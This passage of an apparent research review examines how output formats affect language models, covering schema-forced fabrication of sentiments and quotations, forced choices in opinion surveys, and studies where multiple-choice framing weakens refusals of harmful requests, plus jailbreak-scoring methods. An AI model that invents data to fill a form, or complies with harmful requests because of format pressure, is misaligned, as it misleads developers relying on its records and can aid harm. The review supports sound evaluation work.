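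Some of the difference comes from how the two teams scored answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it, so a decoder that supplied a missing brace could raise the score. Lee and colleagues had already given credit for such answers. The largest gains that Nguyen and colleagues found, up to 17.4 points, came from grammars that also contained information about the answer. One puzzle, for example, asked for the last letters of four names joined together, and the grammar allowed only four-letter answers.

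*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for three open-weight models. Asking for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B therefore accounts for most of the disagreement. Enforcement seems to reduce accuracy only slightly for most models but severely for a few, including GPT-5.4 nano in formats other than JSON, so developers have to test their particular model and format.

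### Longer schemas and harder problems

Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that its accuracy on hard math problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. Lee and colleagues' math schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, while Fan's prompt ran to 1,774 characters and asked for the known values, the approach, a check of each step and more. With a single reasoning field, Haiku did slightly better than in free prose.

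Most of Haiku's drop in accuracy came from the 2,048-token limit, which it hit in 49% of its replies. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, but its accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. To separate the effect of the layout from that of the added requirements, Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose, and GPT-4o mini scored 53.7%. About 19 of the 28 lost points therefore came from the layout and the other 9 from the added requirements.

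A very short schema can lower accuracy even more if it leaves no room for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free prose, 17.0% when the JSON held only the answer, and 58.7% when the JSON also had a reasoning field.

Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so it lowers accuracy when a problem is near the limit of what the model can do. Claude Opus 4.7's drop from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition math fits this idea, but the difference is only seven problems out of 133 and wasn't statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first lost no accuracy with the long schema, scoring 93%, but scored 60% and 63% in two later reruns. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model, since its scores in the other conditions held steady. Even so, the reruns make it harder to say that strong models are unaffected.

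Long schemas don't always reduce accuracy. *Prove What You Can* (2026) prompted five recent models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for detailed logical derivations in JSON, with a free-text reasoning field at the start of every part. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, accuracy was within 0.1 points on one set of problems and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

### Models from late 2026

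Response requirements still change the decisions of much stronger models. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group when one preference was unknown. Sometimes the same apartment was best whatever that preference was, and the model should have chosen it. In other cases, the model needed to ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement. The tasks came in similar-looking pairs, and only one task in each pair called for asking or proposing a change. When the prompt included explicit JSON requirements, GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly in 98.33% of pairs, up from 76.67% without them.

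Layout alone doesn't explain this gain. GPT-6 Astra's replies were already valid JSON under the original prompt, and the added text specified what each kind of reply had to contain. Clearer instructions could account for the entire improvement.

A format can also change what models write without making it less accurate. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports less varied answers in JSON and XML than in prose. When models were tested individually, only six changed significantly, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all six became less varied. YAML and CSV had weaker effects that weren't significant. The researchers point out that JSON and XML are the formats in which models learn to make function calls.

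### When models break the requested format

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models schemas in their prompts but did not enforce the schemas. Verma checked each reply with a program and sent any error back to the model for another try. Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.5% of the time. After retries, 948 of 973 runs succeeded.

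In 60.5% of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off a block of code. Removing the fence fixed fewer than half of these, because most of the remaining outputs also exceeded a length limit. GPT-4o typically failed by returning the schema itself instead of filling it in.

Verma measured whether replies fit the schema, not whether they were correct, and the two results can differ. In one case, the schema required an identifier that began with a letter, but the item's name was a street address. A GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which was faithful to the name but failed the check. A decoder enforcing the rule would have blocked the first digit, and the record would have passed with a different identifier.

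## Experiments on fields that cannot be filled honestly

The questions in the accuracy experiments had right answers, and the formats allowed them. Usman's *PhantomFill* experiment, from July 2026, uses questions that cannot be answered from the input. Some of its forms have a way to mark a question as unanswerable, and others don't.

### How the experiment worked

Usman generated forty social-media posts like the one in the opening example, with a count of replies but none of their text. Their subjects included health, city policy and personal finance. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted, in three layouts:

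- two to four sentences of prose;
- JSON in which every field had an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null;
- JSON with required fields and no escape values, which asked for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

The four closed models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude, also worked on twenty customer-support tickets. Each ticket listed details such as the call's length, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had a note that no transcript existed instead of the customer's words. The form asked for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quotation.

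Usman deliberately left out the evidence, so any definite claim about the replies or the customer counted as a fabrication, and a simple program could score the JSON. Scoring the prose required a judge model, which agreed with a second judge 93% of the time. Usman also ran versions with the evidence present, to check whether the judge flagged too much or a model declined everything. The judge flagged no fabrications when a post came with three replies that all pointed the same way. When a ticket came with its transcript, all four closed models filled in every field correctly in all 20 trials.

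The table gives the fabrication rate for posts without visible replies, starting with the models that fabricated least in prose. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except that Opus had 53 in each JSON layout.

| Model | Prose (%) | JSON with escape values (%) | JSON with required fields only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
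| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 fabricated in one of 40 prose trials, in none of the trials with escape values, and in every trial with required fields and no escape values. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Haiku never fabricated on the required-field form because it refused the form in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill it in honestly. Opus broke the format in 39 of its 53 trials. These replies are honest, but a program expecting JSON would treat them as errors. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced no fabrications and no broken records.

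GPT-5.5 showed the same reversal on the tickets, fabricating nothing in prose or with escape values but 20 times out of 20 with required fields. None of the Claude models fabricated anything about the customers in any layout, even Sonnet, which had invented the mood of a crowd 90% of the time. Usman suggests that models may learn from safety training that putting words in one person's mouth is a harm, while a claim about a crowd is just a summary. Another suggestion is that the fabrication was more obvious in the ticket form because it required a word-for-word quotation. But the form for the posts also required a representative quotation, so that can't be the whole explanation. These results show that a good score on one kind of form doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

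### Which fields the models made up

In the ticket experiment, GPT-5.5 invented a value for the sentiment enum in all 20 trials, for the list of complaints in 3, and for the quotation in none. In the quotation field, which accepted free text, it wrote that no quotation was available. The enum did not allow such a note, so the model inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated".

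Someone who has already called three times may well be frustrated, and a support manager might want that inference. But the finished record doesn't mark it as a guess, so a program that counts frustrated customers will treat it like a sentiment taken from a transcript.

Usman concludes that fabrication occurs mostly in enums and in lists with a minimum length, because neither can include a disclaimer. The evidence is much stronger for enums. GPT-5.5 invented nothing in 17 of the 20 complaint lists, although it made up three themes for a post with no visible replies.

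On the tickets, Opus declined in a way that the experiment's design didn't account for. It ignored the required fields and returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal. It still breaks a program that expects the original fields, but it gives the developer a machine-readable explanation.

### When the decoder enforces the form

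To prevent prose refusals like Haiku's, Usman reran five of the open-weight models under constrained decoding. Without an escape value, they fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. These rates are weak evidence about the models, which had no honest way to fill in the sentiment field.

The version with legal escape values is more informative. All five models fabricated in all 40 of their trials. They never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they used it twelve times for a field on how controversial the post was. A typical record of this kind contained "positive" for the reaction, three themes, a quotation from a reply that nobody wrote, and "insufficient_evidence" for the level of controversy.

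Usman interprets this as models using the escape value only where they don't have to give up an answer to do so. Twelve cases, nine from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, are weak evidence for that. But the result does show that the decoder wasn't the main obstacle. Masking can leave an escape value unused when a model puts its probability on other wordings of the same idea, but these five models had already fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials when the prompt offered escape values and nothing was masked.

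### Did the form cause the fabrication?

For most of the models, the table can't support Usman's claim that the form itself causes hallucination. Eight of the nine open-weight models already fabricated in at least 82% of prose trials, so a form could add at most 18 points. The ninth, Gemma 4 e4B, rose from 65% to 100%. Among the closed models, Opus went from no fabrications to seven, Sonnet fell slightly, and Haiku fell from 55% to zero because it rejected the form. Only GPT-5.5 showed a clean reversal, though it did so with both the posts and the tickets.

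GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing when the JSON allowed escape values. Its answers changed because it lost any valid way to decline, not because the format was JSON. This claim is narrower than the paper's and more useful to developers.

The required-field score counted every legal value for the sentiment as a fabrication, so a model that completed the form was scored as fabricating no matter how many disclaimers it wrote in the other fields. The 100% scores therefore measure how often models followed the form. They are still useful because models did not have to follow it, and Haiku and Opus mostly didn't.

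The forms also requested more information, although Usman writes that the layouts differed only in format. A model can answer a general question about people's reactions by stating only that it has no replies, whereas a form has separate fields for a sentiment, themes and a quotation. A better control would have requested all of these in prose, as Fan did with the long math schema.

Usman also tested whether an explicit instruction would prevent fabrication, telling models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. But Phi-4 went from always fabricating to never doing so, by returning null in every field even though the schema didn't allow it. Each model had only ten trials, and ten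 fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. Still, developers who use a prompt instruction to prevent made-up answers shouldn't assume it will still work when they switch to JSON.

Usman worked alone and used synthetic inputs in English. He reached the closed models through command-line coding tools, whose hidden system prompts might have affected the results. Usman argues that such prompts would have made the reversal look smaller. They could also have made it look bigger, since a coding assistant's prompt may favor the output a program expects. Repeating the GPT-5.5 trials through the ordinary developer interface would settle this.

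### Escape values as a remedy

Adding escape values solved the problem completely for GPT-5.5 but helped the open-weight models much less. Usman overstates this by writing that all nine open-weight models ignored them. Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 60% of trials with escape values, compared with 88% in prose and 100% with required fields.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) is an independent check using small models. (A different Lee is the lead author on the format-tax experiments.) Three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters had to pick one of ten tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool fitted. The prompt explained the "None" option, and the decoder always allowed it. Each model answered 200 requests that had a suitable tool and 200 that didn't.

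Lee compared free answers of up to 256 tokens, answers cut off after one line, and one-line answers that could contain only a listed tool or "None". Having both unconstrained conditions matters because a grammar also decides where an answer ends, and cutting an answer short can itself make it worse. The table compares the free answers with the constrained ones for requests in English.

| Model | Correct "None" answers when free (%) | Correct "None" answers when constrained (%) | Change in correct tool choices (points) |
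|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0 | 35.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0 | 50.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 48.2 | +59.6 |

The constraint made the models better at choosing a tool but worse at recognizing when they shouldn't choose one. With requests in Korean, correct "None" answers fell by 24.5 points for the mid-sized model and hardly changed for the others. The smallest model's Korean result barely moved because cutting the answer short lowered it by 20 points and the grammar raised it by 19.5. Most of the points that grammars recovered across the study came from replies that had contained no readable answer, so Lee concludes that a grammar repairs output without improving the decision behind it.

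Lee also measured how much probability each model had put on answers the grammar would forbid. In an exploratory analysis, the loss of "None" answers did not vary with this probability below about 48% but rose steeply above it, which is consistent with how masking works. The study covers only very small models, which are the ones developers most often need to constrain.

Companies that sell structured output already warn about forms that don't let a model leave a field blank. dottxt's *Optional fields*, a guide from a maker of constrained-decoding software, says that making every field required forces a model to hallucinate missing values. It recommends requiring only the fields an application can't work without. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, fields in its service are optional unless the developer marks them as required, and a model with too little context answers mainly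 from its training data. The service's models also use the description attached to each field, so developers can use it to explain when an escape value applies.

A developer can also give the model an alternative format for the whole reply, to use when it lacks information. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported meaningless values in their records, including a default value of 1970 and an invalid email address. A reply about the 1970 value suggested letting the model choose between the normal record and an "insufficient_info" record. This is close to the structured refusal that Opus improvised, except that the program is written to handle it.

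Some benchmarks encourage the opposite habit. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests data extraction from images, instructs models to fill required fields even when the value is missing. If the schema has no default, the model is to enter a hash mark in a text field and the first listed value in an enum. A reader can recognize the hash mark as a placeholder but can't tell the enum value from a real answer. A model could score well on such a test by doing what *PhantomFill* counts as fabrication.

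### Opinions and forced choices

When asked whether the rich pay too much tax, many chat models set out both sides, even though they aren't missing any data. A questionnaire that offers only degrees of agreement rules out that reply, much as the sentiment field ruled out "no data". A researcher who records the forced answer as a preference is making a mistake, although the answer itself isn't false in the way an invented quotation is. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) raises this problem with questionnaires in general.

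*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) made the classic case for this concern using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, four levels of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer. Without such prompts, four of the ten models in the 2024 study never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant did so only 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95% included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63% argued for both sides, and only 6% were outright refusals.

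They then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write about the same propositions in blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts. The prompt still required a clear stance, so the test compared open writing with multiple choice without letting the models stay neutral. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched the other way. Random variation would have produced switches in both directions, so the models probably had some tendency to agree when picking from a list or to disagree when writing. Even within the multiple-choice format, small changes to the question's wording made GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 23 propositions.

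Those models are now old, but newer ones also give neutral answers that a forced choice would hide. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they chose one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

Mahajan and colleagues also ranked sixteen values by each model's answers and compared that ranking with its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank values in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas, because only its firmer preferences counted. When models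 could decline in both, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because so few definite choices remained. A model's measured consistency therefore depends on where the researcher allows a neutral answer.

A middle option doesn't fully solve this. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) cite research on human respondents showing that answers such as "maybe" are ambiguous and differ from declining to answer. They let models respond freely, counted "prefer not to answer" separately, and measured political lean only in the remaining replies. The two standard models they tested, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama, often avoided the questions. The distinction also applies to data forms. In a sentiment field, "mixed" and "neutral" are claims about what people think, so neither can serve as an escape value.

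Forced choices may also change which way a model leans, but this is less settled. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) suggests that they may have created the left-wing lean that many studies report. (This is not the Tam who led the early JSON experiments.) The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote balanced completions for 84 open-ended prompts, many on disputed political subjects. But Tam compares these with other researchers' questionnaire results, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Giving the same model the same issues in both formats would test it more directly.

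*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of having models judge government restrictions on rights. The models either gave a number from 1 to 5 or wrote a paragraph that GPT-4.1 then scored on the same scale. The two methods gave similar results for Qwen 2.5 72B and very different ones for Llama 3.3 70B. Four people also rated 20 of the scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from them when giving a number, but nine did when writing freely, and most of those nine were more willing than the people to accept the restrictions. The human sample is tiny, and two people who checked the scoring chose exactly the same category only 56% of the time. Still, the result suggests that a closed format can make a model look closer to human opinion than it is in ordinary writing.

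Results can differ even between two closed formats. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B's answers were closest to human answers when it had to choose one option and furthest from them when it rated each option on a scale. Gemma 12B showed the reverse. Part of the difference came from how the researchers calculated the scores rather than from a change in what the models favored.

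Other results suggest more stability. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "Skip" option to yes-or-no questions about social groups. Models used it, but their remaining answers rarely shifted by more than 5 percentage points. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers between multiple-choice and open-ended questions about values. According to *MillStone* (2025), this was especially true of models with at least 34 billion parameters, and models were sometimes more consistent than people. These findings are compatible with the high rates of neutral answers, because a model may decline most of the time and still lean the same way whenever it does answer. A forced choice would then exaggerate how firm its views are without reversing them.

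Some apparent format effects come from the question itself. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to a Swiss election questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire and with centrist ones on the referendums. Both tests allowed only fixed answers, so the shift probably has more to do with moving from general proposals to actual laws than with the answer format. The models also didn't always follow the prompt's instruction to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions when given a short German summary, but only 13% when given the full official text.

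Developers and researchers have started to test models' opinions in the settings where people encounter them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* says that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use, and the company uses open-ended prompts instead. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) combines the two approaches by asking models five direct questions about a politician's post and having them write a reply and a comment.

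Prompts for open-ended writing can also steer a model, though. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. When the prompt was worded neutrally, GPT produced mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of them, and no model refused most of the time on any issue. When the prompt asked for a text supporting one side, every model mostly wrote for that side on at least 97% of the issues.

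## Experiments on harmful requests: refusal in prose and in closed formats

Closed formats can draw out guesses and opinions that a model would withhold in prose. *When Choices Become Risks*, from April 2026, tests 14 models to see whether these formats also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

### The main experiment

The researchers wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and translated them into English, with 60 in each of five categories: public disorder, deceiving institutions, violence, property crime and fraud, and invasion of privacy. Each question had four possible answers, all harmful. Every model received every question in seven formats. The first was an open question, later ones left less and less room to decline, and the last few also asked for increasing elaboration. The formats existed only in the prompt, so a model could always ignore them and refuse. Masking by a decoder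 therefore can't explain any drop in refusals.

Two measures track the harmful compliance rate. The broad one counts replies that help with the request or endorse one of the harmful answers. The strict one is meant to count only actionable help, such as concrete steps. On the strict measure, the average for open questions was 4.7% in Chinese and 5.0% in English. It peaked at 53.4% and 51.7% in the fifth format, then fell to 31.6% and 44.1% in the seventh, which required the most elaboration. All five categories followed the same general pattern.

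The models behind those averages differed widely. Mistral 7B alone accounts for more than half of the low starting average, because it gave actionable help on 37.3% of the open questions in Chinese and 42.3% in English. At the peak, the nine proprietary models averaged 35% in Chinese and 30% in English, while the open-weight models averaged 81% and 84%. The table uses the broad measure and gives each model's highest rate across the formats.

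| Model | Open question, English (%) | Peak, English (%) | Peak, Chinese (%) | English peak after adding an option to refuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7 | 21.3 | 39.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.7 | 34.7 | 43.3 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 1.0 |
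| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.7 | 74.7 | 82.7 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3 | 96.7 | 72.3 | 6.7 |

Models that refuse harmful requests in prose may still comply with them in closed formats. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each complied with about 1% of the open questions in English, but their compliance in closed formats peaked at 4.3% and 96.7%, respectively. Newer models weren't always safer, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview had higher peaks than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both languages.

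The fall after the peak was steep for some models and almost absent for others. On the Chinese questions, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 78.0% to 6.0% as soon as the format asked for more elaboration. On the English questions, DeepSeek V3.2 never fell below 93%. Competing objectives alone don't easily explain a fall, because a longer instruction gives the model more to comply with. A request for detail may look more like the requests that models learned to refuse in prose, which would fit mismatched generalization. But the formats differ in both how strongly they instruct the model and how much room they leave it, so this experiment can't identify the cause.

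The researchers also had three models write 300 questions each, in Chinese only. These questions raised the peak for every model. Claude Sonnet 4's peak rose from 5.7% to between 57.0% and 99.7%, depending on which model had written the questions. Models also complied more often when the same questions were open. GPT-4o's rate on open questions rose from 1.0% to between 10.3% and 18.3%, so many of the machine-written questions were probably closer to the border of what a model should refuse. The researchers applied only the broad measure to these questions, so the rates are poor evidence of how much real help the models gave.

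### How researchers score harmful compliance

The easiest way to score a reply is to search it for phrases such as "I can't" and count everything else as compliance, but this counts replies that dodge the question or make no sense as harmful help. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used a set of 330 replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. None was an outright refusal, but human labelers found that only 73 gave the harmful help requested. Counting non-refusals would have put the rate of harmful help at 100% instead of 22%.

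Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a score that also takes the quality of the help into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 0 to 1. A vague reply that doesn't refuse but gets 0.25 on both scales scores 0.25, whereas a phrase search would give it 1. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, the phrase search overrated harm by 0.484 on average, and the new score by 0.012. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable, which helps explain why so many non-refusals were useless. Required formats can also lower accuracy, so they may have the same effect.

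Phrase searches can also distort comparisons between conditions. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, rescored a set of replies with a keyword-based refusal detector and found that the detector would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

A model can also say it refuses and then comply, or agree and then not comply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore scored each reply by whether the model complied, regardless of what it said it would do. Their 16 models complied fully with 17% of 200 harmful requests in prose and partly with another 4%. That is about four times the starting rate in *When Choices Become Risks*. The two studies used different requests and models, so a closed-format rate means little without a prose rate from the same requests and model.

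Most researchers now use a judge model, and judges vary in accuracy. Of the six automated scorers that Mu tested, the one closest to human labels splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It matched the human labels on 95.2% of the 330 replies. A scorer that gives one overall verdict matched them on 85.5%. Its published error rates imply that it flagged 85 replies as harmful, of which 30 were not, and missed 18 that were.

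Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and gave it twelve versions of the same instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful compliance rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on identical replies, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Agreement between pairs of versions averaged 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. It fell to 0.47 when Zhang spread the versions across three judge models. Copyright questions were the most sensitive to these changes, probably because it is often debatable whether a reply to one is harmful.

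*When Choices Become Risks* checks its automated labels more thoroughly than most studies. For the broad measure, GPT-4o judged each reply under three differently worded sets of instructions, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The strict measure used a single set of instructions. The researchers also labeled 300 replies by hand, with two people labeling each reply. Agreement between the two people had a kappa of 0.90 on the broad measure and 0.83 on the strict one. The automated labels matched the human labels 96.0% and 92.7% of the time, respectively.

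Errors matter most when they differ between the conditions under comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and method, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges close to chance when attacks and models differed from those used to validate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of replies are truly harmful in both prose and a closed format, and that the judge catches 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies in prose but 15% in the closed format, the measured rates are:

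prose: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

closed format: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.75%

The format would appear to triple harmful compliance without changing it. *When Choices Become Risks* gives the judge's accuracy only for all seven formats together, so some error of this kind is possible, but it is unlikely to explain the main result. The judge made about 22 errors on the strict measure in the hand-labeled sample, which included 60 replies in the fifth format. Even if all 22 errors had been in those 60 replies and in the same direction, they would have moved that format's rate by 37 points, less than the rise of nearly 50.

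A bigger concern is that, for the strict measure, the judge was told to count a reply as harmful if it gives reasons for a harmful answer, even without any steps. The fifth format asked for some elaboration, and 95% of the Chinese replies and 93% of the English replies that met the broad measure in that format also met the strict one. Some of the 53.4% therefore probably consists of arguments for a listed answer rather than practical instructions. The people who checked the labels used a narrower definition and still mostly agreed with the judge, which suggests that such cases don't make up most of the total.

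### Choosing an answer and supplying help

Someone who writes four harmful answers and asks a model to choose one already has the ideas. The model's choice may tell them which is most promising, and its reasons may add something, but this helps them less than a plan the model devised from scratch.

Three further tests in *When Choices Become Risks* suggest that much of the harm came from the listed answers. Removing them cut GPT-4o's broad rate from 31.0% to 8.7%, while removing the request for elaboration left it almost unchanged at 30.0%. Without that request, most of the replies counted in the 30.0% can have contained little beyond a choice. The third test kept the harmful questions but replaced the listed answers with harmless ones. Across four models, the rate of harmful replies on the strict measure fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to at most 2.0%. The models still chose answers at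 a high rate rather than going back to refusing, and they rarely added harmful content that wasn't on the list.

The researchers take the last result as evidence that the habit of completing a multiple-choice task can't by itself explain the failures. They are right, but the result also limits how serious the failures are. The models endorsed harmful suggestions that they should have rejected, but the experiment gives much weaker evidence that a closed format makes them produce harmful knowledge.

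A model's choice can matter more when a program acts on it, as in a moderation system or a tool call. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that describing tools in a schema weakens the internal signal associated with refusal.

Epifantsev and colleagues found a similar loss of refusals without using lists of harmful plans. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 exam-style questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, each with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. When they asked the questions without the answer choices, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 1%. With the choices included, both models almost always gave a letter, even for questions they usually refused in the open version. Llama was about as accurate on the questions it usually refused as on the rest.

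They traced the change to the instruction that fixed the form of the answer. For questions that Llama usually refused, the probability that its reply would begin with the first word of a refusal was about 0.5 when the answers were listed without that instruction, and about 0.05 with it. This experiment removed the instruction, whereas in the GPT-4o experiment removing the listed answers made the biggest difference. Both results may have the same explanation. The instruction may suppress the refusal while the list supplies something harmful to choose, so removing either one would lower the measured harm. Testing both changes on the same model and questions would show whether that is right.

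A correct answer on a multiple-choice exam also measures a model's knowledge more than its willingness to help. A developer who uses such a test to judge safety can learn what the model knows about a dangerous subject, but not whether it would refuse to explain that subject.

### Dangerous answers to harmless questions

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) reported a more reassuring result in *Wait, that's not an option*. They gave three models 50 questions in which every listed answer was unsafe or plainly wrong. For example, the options for a question about household cleaning were two dangerous practices. The models usually refused to choose, though less often as the instructions became stricter.

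| Model | Told that the answers might all be wrong (%) | No hint (%) | Told to choose anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 96 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 88 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94 | 80 | 60 |

*When Choices Become Risks* attributes the difference to the questions. Someone who asks how to clean safely has a legitimate aim that a dangerous answer fails to meet, so the model can reject that answer as wrong. When the aim itself is harmful, a harmful answer fits the question and nothing about the multiple-choice task marks it as a mistake, so the model has to refuse the whole task.

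The two results may also be closer than they look. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-4o failed to refuse 32% of the time, similar to its peaks of 31.0% and 34.3% in the later study. The questions and scoring differ, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, the 30-point drop from the mildest instructions to the strictest, on the same questions, shows how much of an apparent format effect can come from the strength of the instruction.

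Góral and colleagues also gave models simple sums with only two answer options, both wrong. GPT-4o got every sum right when a correct answer was listed, but when both were wrong and it had no hint, it picked a wrong answer every time. It picked dangerous advice only 12% of the time, so its safety training evidently still had an effect in the closed format.

Training can make this kind of deference worse. A version of Qwen2-Math-7B without chat training objected to the wrong sums 99% of the time, compared with 16% for the version trained on human preferences. This fits the competing-objectives explanation, but not every model follows the pattern. DeepSeekMath-7B's objection rate fell from 92% to 12% after training to follow instructions, then rose to 100% after further training on human preferences. People have the same weakness. Of 50 volunteers, 14 failed to spot any of three trick questions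 with no right answer.

### Newer models

*When Choices Become Risks* tested models as recent as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from 2025. Gringras used February 2026 versions of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and put 220 matched questions to them in open and multiple-choice form. The models scored better on safety when the questions were open, rising from 94.3% to 99.2% on a test of social bias, from 79.3% to 85.0% on truthfulness, and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 32.9 points and GPT-5.2 only 2.9.

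A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the open ones, so some of the gap may come from this difference in scoring. More importantly, none of these tests includes requests for harmful help. The results suggest that closed formats still affect how safe recent models appear, but they don't show whether such formats still weaken refusals.

### Remedies

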